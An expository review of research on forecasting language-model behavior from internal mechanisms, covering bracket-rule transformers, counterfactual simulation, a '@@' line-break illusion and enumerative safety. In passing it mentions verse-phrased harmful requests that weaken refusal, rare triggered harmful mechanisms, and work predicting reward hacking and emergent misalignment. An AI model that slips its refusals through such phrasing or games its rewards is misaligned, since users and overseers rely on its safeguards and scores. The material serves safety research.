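Inputs that are new to a model trained on much of the internet can be hard to find. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) solves this with invented nouns such as "wug" and "wugs". The researchers look for the mechanisms behind singular and plural agreement, add the invented nouns to the model, and test whether the same mechanisms give consistent predictions for them.

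The Brier score is a standard proper rule for yes-or-no outcomes. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. To see why the rule rewards honesty, suppose the event has a true probability of q. The expected score for a forecast of p is

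q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the part (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q.

Suppose a developer forecasts whether a model will refuse eight harmful requests. Four are in plain English, and four are in verse, a form nobody has tried on this model. One set of forecasts uses the library's entry for a feature that leads to refusal, along with a record of what weakens it. The baseline forecasts use the model's past refusal rate on the same subjects.

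| Request | Did the model refuse? | Library forecast | Baseline forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 1 | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Plain 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Plain 3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Plain 4 | no | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Verse 1 | yes | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Verse 2 | no | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Verse 3 | no | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Verse 4 | no | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **Brier score, plain** | | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| **Brier score, verse** | | 0.095 | 0.410 |
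| **Brier score, all** | | 0.080 | 0.210 |

The library wins overall, but only because of the requests in verse. A developer who tested plain requests alone would conclude that past behavior is the better guide. (Eight cases are far too few for a real test.)

Most of the studies below report a different measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the event happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the library scores 1 and the baseline 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a high value doesn't show that the probabilities are right. If the developer halved every library forecast, the AUROC would still be 1, but the Brier score would rise from 0.08 to 0.21.

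### Transformers that learned one of two bracket rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used whole models as the new cases to forecast. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. One possible rule accepts only properly nested strings, in which all the brackets pair up and each opening bracket comes before its closing one, as in (()()). A simpler rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

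Half of the training strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were properly nested, and the other half met neither condition. A model could therefore get every answer right either by counting brackets or by checking nesting. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 strings such as `)(()`, which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested. A model that counts brackets will accept these strings, while one that checks nesting will reject them.

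The models had one to three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. They also differed in random seed and in weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Sixty-six models accepted all the new strings, 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and only three rejected every one.

To forecast which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads on familiar strings. One can check nesting by keeping a running count of opening brackets minus closing ones:

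| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running count | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The count falls below zero at the third bracket, which closes a bracket that was never opened. Li and colleagues call such a position a violation. They looked at where each head attends from the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. They classified a head as tracking nesting if its attention cleanly separated violations from other positions on at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

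Almost all of these heads belonged to one of two types. *Violation-detecting heads* always attend more to violations. *Sign-matching heads* attend to violations if the running count ends below zero, and to the other positions if it does not. Among models with any head that tracks nesting, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% only the violation-detecting type, and 8% both.

The forecast was that a model with at least one such head would reject the new strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. Of all the models that rejected most of the strings, 68% had such a head. The others apparently applied the nesting rule without a head that this test could detect.

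### How the heads compared with simpler predictors

Li and colleagues also tested several predictors on models held out from fitting. In one test, they fitted the predictors on 150 randomly chosen models and applied them to the other 120, repeating this 50 times. In a harder test, they held out all 30 models that shared a particular depth and weight decay. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Predictor | Random held-out models | Models with unseen settings |
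|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar models were available for comparison, knowing how a model was trained was more useful than looking inside it. Depth alone was enough to predict many cases, since no one-layer model learned the nesting rule. But in unfamiliar settings, the training details were almost useless, while the heads were still somewhat informative. The refusal example showed the same pattern.

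The second row of the table weakens the case for a library of named parts. The statistics in that row included how far along the string a head's attention was centered and how large its biggest attention weight was. None of them refers to nesting, yet they predicted slightly better than the heads did. The models' internals contained useful information, but describing it in terms of nesting only made the forecasts easier to understand and check, not more accurate.

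The held-out models also came from the same experiment as the others. Forecasts about models that nobody had yet trained would be a stronger test.

### What the bracket models warn about

A head's description could fail on the new strings even when the forecast succeeded. Every new string's running count ends at zero, so the sign-matching heads should have attended to positions without violations. A quarter of them consistently attended to the violations more instead. None of the violation-detecting heads showed such a reversal.

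Some predictive heads also worked against the rule they predicted. Li and colleagues ablated the heads' attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the new strings, as expected if those heads help apply the rule, but models with sign-matching heads rejected more. Ablating one head at a time or substituting each head's average attention pattern gave similar results.

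This finding depends on classifying the heads by their behavior on the new strings, which a forecaster would not know in advance. When Li and colleagues instead classified them by their behavior on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to make models reject fewer new strings. The heads used for the forecasts may therefore have supported the rule more often than the main result suggests.

The effect of an ablation on familiar strings poorly predicted its effect on new ones (correlation 0.24). Ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain backup circuits, like those in GPT-2, that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If so, a library built by testing components only on ordinary inputs may omit some that matter on unusual ones.

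Another rule, which nobody had intended, appeared in 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay. These models judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. They could not have been using this shortcut on familiar strings, where it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Many other one-layer models appeared to use it temporarily during training. Li and colleagues suspect that it came from a leftover circuit that the models had learned to suppress only on familiar strings. Someone who studied the finished models on familiar strings would have had little reason to include that circuit in a library.

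### Models that turn statements into questions

The second set consisted of language models that turned English statements into questions. "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules gave the right answer on every training sentence, but they differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

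Li and colleagues studied 79 models, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters. They looked in the first three layers for an attention head that attends to the main auxiliary just before the model writes the question. Fifty-nine models had one, and 76% of those followed the main-clause rule on new sentences. Of all the models that followed the rule, 85% had such a head.

These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the main-clause rule. Guessing that every model follows it would be right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for a forecast based on whether each model has the head. Assigning a probability of 76% to models with the head and 40% to the rest would give a Brier score of about 0.20, against 0.22 for assigning 67% to all of them, so knowing which models have the head improves the forecast only slightly.

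The models had the same design and training settings, so those details could not distinguish them. Predictions based on the heads reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 for predictions based on the general attention statistics. Ablating the heads changed the models' use of the rule by less than one percentage point on average, so in this case the predictive heads neither supported nor suppressed the rule.

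### Predicting errors on altered prompts

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied a single larger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used its internal mechanisms to predict whether its answers to altered prompts were correct. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works like this on indirect object identification, where the model has to supply the right name:

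1. Find the part of the model's activity that records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Swapping this part between two familiar prompts should change the answer accordingly.
2. Run the model on an altered prompt and copy that part of its activity.
3. Insert the copy into familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the copy represents "second name", inserting it into "Carl and Dana met before Dana gave a book to" should change the answer from Carl to Dana.
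4. Count how often the answers change as they should. A high share suggests that the model has used its normal method on the altered prompt, and that its answer there is correct.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two baselines. One was the model's confidence, measured as the probability it gave to its own answer. The other was a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using activity at the last token of the prompt. The table shows AUROC for five of the ten altered settings and, for confidence, reports only the best of four versions of the score.

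| Task and alteration | Model's accuracy, before → after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Different currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Completing a sentence with a name, in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, with different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
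| Multiple-choice exams, with distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten settings, but it had no such advantage on familiar prompts. The probe scored 0.96 on the original price task, ahead of 0.91 for counterfactual simulation. A test on familiar prompts alone would therefore have favored the probe, even though its score fell to 0.63 when the currency changed.

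The advantage was small for multiple-choice exams, which cover subjects from law to algebra. For these exams, Huang and colleagues could use only the mechanism for choosing among lettered options. In general, the method requires researchers to know how the model does the task.

The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If a model is right 91% of the time, even a method with a good AUROC may raise many false alarms. For example, a method that flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones would flag about 25 of every 100 answers, and only about seven of those would be wrong.

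Counterfactual simulation also needs the model's activity on the altered prompt, so someone has to run the model first. It can flag a doubtful answer when the correct one is unknown, but it cannot forecast the response to a prompt that has not been written yet. Li and colleagues' forecasts used only familiar inputs and are closer to what a developer needs before release.

### An illusion predicted from a counting mechanism

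Knowing a mechanism can also suggest where a model will fail. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word will fit. It receives text as tokens of varying length, so counting tokens does not give the number of characters.

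Gurnee and colleagues traced each part of this calculation. Several attention heads measure line length by attending from one line break back to the previous one. When the researchers examined a wider range of text, they found that these heads sometimes attended to "@@" instead. These characters appear in records of changes to computer code, where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the line break.

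This suggested that "@@" would disrupt the counting in ordinary prose too. The researchers inserted it into a prompt where the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit on the line, and kept the line's length the same. Without "@@", the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. With it, the heads attended partly to those characters, and a line break was no longer the model's top prediction.

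Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions to check whether any odd characters would have the same effect. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat but left it as the top prediction. A few had a much larger effect, and most of those were also associated with code or with separating pieces of text. Sequences that distracted the attention heads more tended to disrupt the prediction more.

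The forecast identified an error that few people would have thought to look for, on inputs unlike those used to find the mechanism. However, it predicted that something would go wrong without giving a probability to score, and the main test used a single prompt. A simple baseline of trying all 180 sequences would also have found "@@", without any knowledge of attention heads. The mechanism's advantage was that it pointed to a particular sequence, which matters more when there are too many to try.

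### Must a predictive entry be causal?

These studies support different views about what belongs in a library. Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behavior. Many features correlate with right answers on familiar prompts, but most of those correlations disappear when the prompts change. In their experiments, the few features that still predicted well were generally ones that affected the answer.

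Li and colleagues reply that a forecast only has to be accurate. They point out that geneticists have linked inherited red hair to tolerance of painkillers through correlations alone. Intervening on a single part can also mislead. Editing a gene, for example, can trigger unrelated processes in the cell, and ablating an attention head may have similar side effects. In their view, a structure can be a trace of the rule a model has learned without helping to carry it out. Their position is close to Dennett's view that patterns are worth recognizing because they predict successfully.

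The disagreement comes partly from what each group compared. Huang and colleagues compared features within one model across different prompts. Li and colleagues compared many models, so they could observe how often a type of head and a type of behavior occurred together. A developer with one large model usually can't make that second comparison, and so has little evidence that a head is a sign of any particular behavior.

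Causal evidence is not sufficient for prediction. Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that strongly affected the model's answer but predicted its errors poorly. The model seemed to compute these features easily whether or not it went on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the more predictive feature when two candidates have similar causal effects.

The choice between correlational and causal entries also depends on their intended use. A correlational entry can be enough for a warning but useless for deciding which component to modify, just as a barometer helps to forecast a storm but moving its needle does not change the weather. The entry may also stop working after the modification. If developers trained a model so that a warning feature was no longer active, the feature's inactivity would not show that the behavior had gone. Causal entries are safer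 when developers plan to intervene or when inputs will change, but a correlational entry that has repeatedly passed tests on new cases is better evidence for a forecast than a causal entry that has not been tested on them.

### Enumerative safety

Some researchers hope to go beyond forecasting particular behaviors and show that a model contains no harmful mechanism. In the informal note *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) says that safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim must hold for every input, whereas machine learning usually measures average performance on familiar kinds of data. Olah suggests that a complete set of features might make such claims possible, but calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

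*Toy Models of Superposition* gave this reasoning earlier. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they could make claims about all of them and perhaps show that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. A complete list could also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for. To make the list, researchers would first have to separate the features that share neurons.

This approach became known as enumerative safety. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) says it might be used to judge a model safe if all its features are safe and desirable for the task, and unsafe if any feature is harmful or has unknown behavior.

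The two conclusions require very different amounts of evidence. A single example is enough to show that a harmful mechanism exists, so even a small library could reveal one. To show that none exists, researchers have to rule out everything the library leaves out. Suppose one prompt in N activates a mechanism, and researchers build a library from n random prompts. The chance that none of their prompts activates it is about

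e^(−n/N)

If a mechanism is active on one in 100 million prompts, a random sample of 10 million prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 million prompts. Even then, the mechanism might appear only once, which may not be enough for it to get an entry in a feature dictionary. If the model answers a billion prompts a day, the mechanism will be active about ten times a day, and a person who knows the trigger can activate it at will.

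Even with a complete list of a model's features, researchers would need to know how those features combine before they could predict harmful behavior. Harmless features, such as one for a chemical and one for step-by-step instructions, can produce harmful behavior together. Some worrying features also have legitimate uses, since a model must be able to represent lies in order to summarize a spy novel. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers had found safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet but had not identified the circuits that use them. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which reported those features, warns that it does not show that any of them are useful for safety.

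Barez and colleagues regard false confidence as perhaps the most insidious risk of this kind of research. People may believe a model is safe because researchers have examined some of its circuits, when the dangerous behavior comes from a part nobody has examined.

Behavioral tests can also estimate the risk of rare harm. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Jones and others that measures how likely each query in a small sample is to produce a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so the method can extrapolate to up to a thousand times more queries. It doesn't guarantee its estimates, but it needs no list of features. An incomplete library would have to improve on these estimates to be useful for this purpose.

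### Forecasts for large models in late 2026

Published forecasts based on model internals still mostly concern small models or narrow tasks. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all evidence linking changes inside a model to later changes in its behavior is retrospective. Researchers find a mechanism in a finished model, then check saved copies from earlier in training to see when it appeared. This can show that a warning sign existed, but not that anyone would have recognized it at the time. Barez and colleagues describe forecasting as underdeveloped for the broader changes in capability that matter for safety.

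Some results are closer to practical use. Barez and colleagues cite 2026 work in which features for a model's persona predicted whether further training would cause emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many other situations. In another study, measurements taken during training predicted later reward hacking with an AUROC of 0.82. Reward hacking is when a model earns high scores without doing what its developers want. The measurements included the variety of the model's outputs and how far its behavior had drifted, so a forecaster could get some of the information without a library.

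*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition planned for 2026 that follows much of the procedure above. Participants predict whether a model that has solved a difficult mathematics problem will still succeed when the problem changes slightly. The models come from the top entries in an earlier mathematics competition. The organizers keep 30 test problems private and plan to use at least eight models, which gives about 240 cases. Entries run on the organizers' servers, so nobody can adjust a forecast after seeing the outcome.

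In early trials with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of its internal activity predicted correctly 58% of the time, and a method based on its confidence while reasoning did so 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied between rounds of testing by about 8 percentage points for the probe and 10 for the confidence method, so it is uncertain whether the probe does better than guessing. The organizers expect that a model's behavior on the original problem will usually not be enough to make a forecast, but they acknowledge that this is an assumption. The competition scores entries by accuracy, which gives no credit for well-judged probabilities.

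Predictors that need no library are improving. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained networks to read a model's written reasoning and forecast both how likely the model was to give the same answer if it ran again and how much its answer would change if someone removed part of the prompt. To create the training data, they ran the model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each shortened version.

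The trained forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text, and used an estimated less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Levy and colleagues started each forecaster as a copy of the model it was to predict, which they found was necessary for strong performance. The forecasters therefore made some use of the model's internals, but nobody had to name or describe a component. They could handle new variants of a familiar type of problem, but needed some further training for a different type. The tests used models of 2 and 7 billion parameters.

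*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's beliefs in some settings and uses them to predict its decisions in others, including subjects and types of instruction left out of the estimate. More capable models were more consistent across settings, so accurate predictions required less information about each setting. If this trend continues, the beliefs and decisions of the largest models may become easier to forecast even as the models' components become harder to list.

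Access to a model's internals does not necessarily help an investigator. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents examined other models. Some agents had tools for reading the models' internal activity, but these tools gave no clear advantage over testing the models' behavior.
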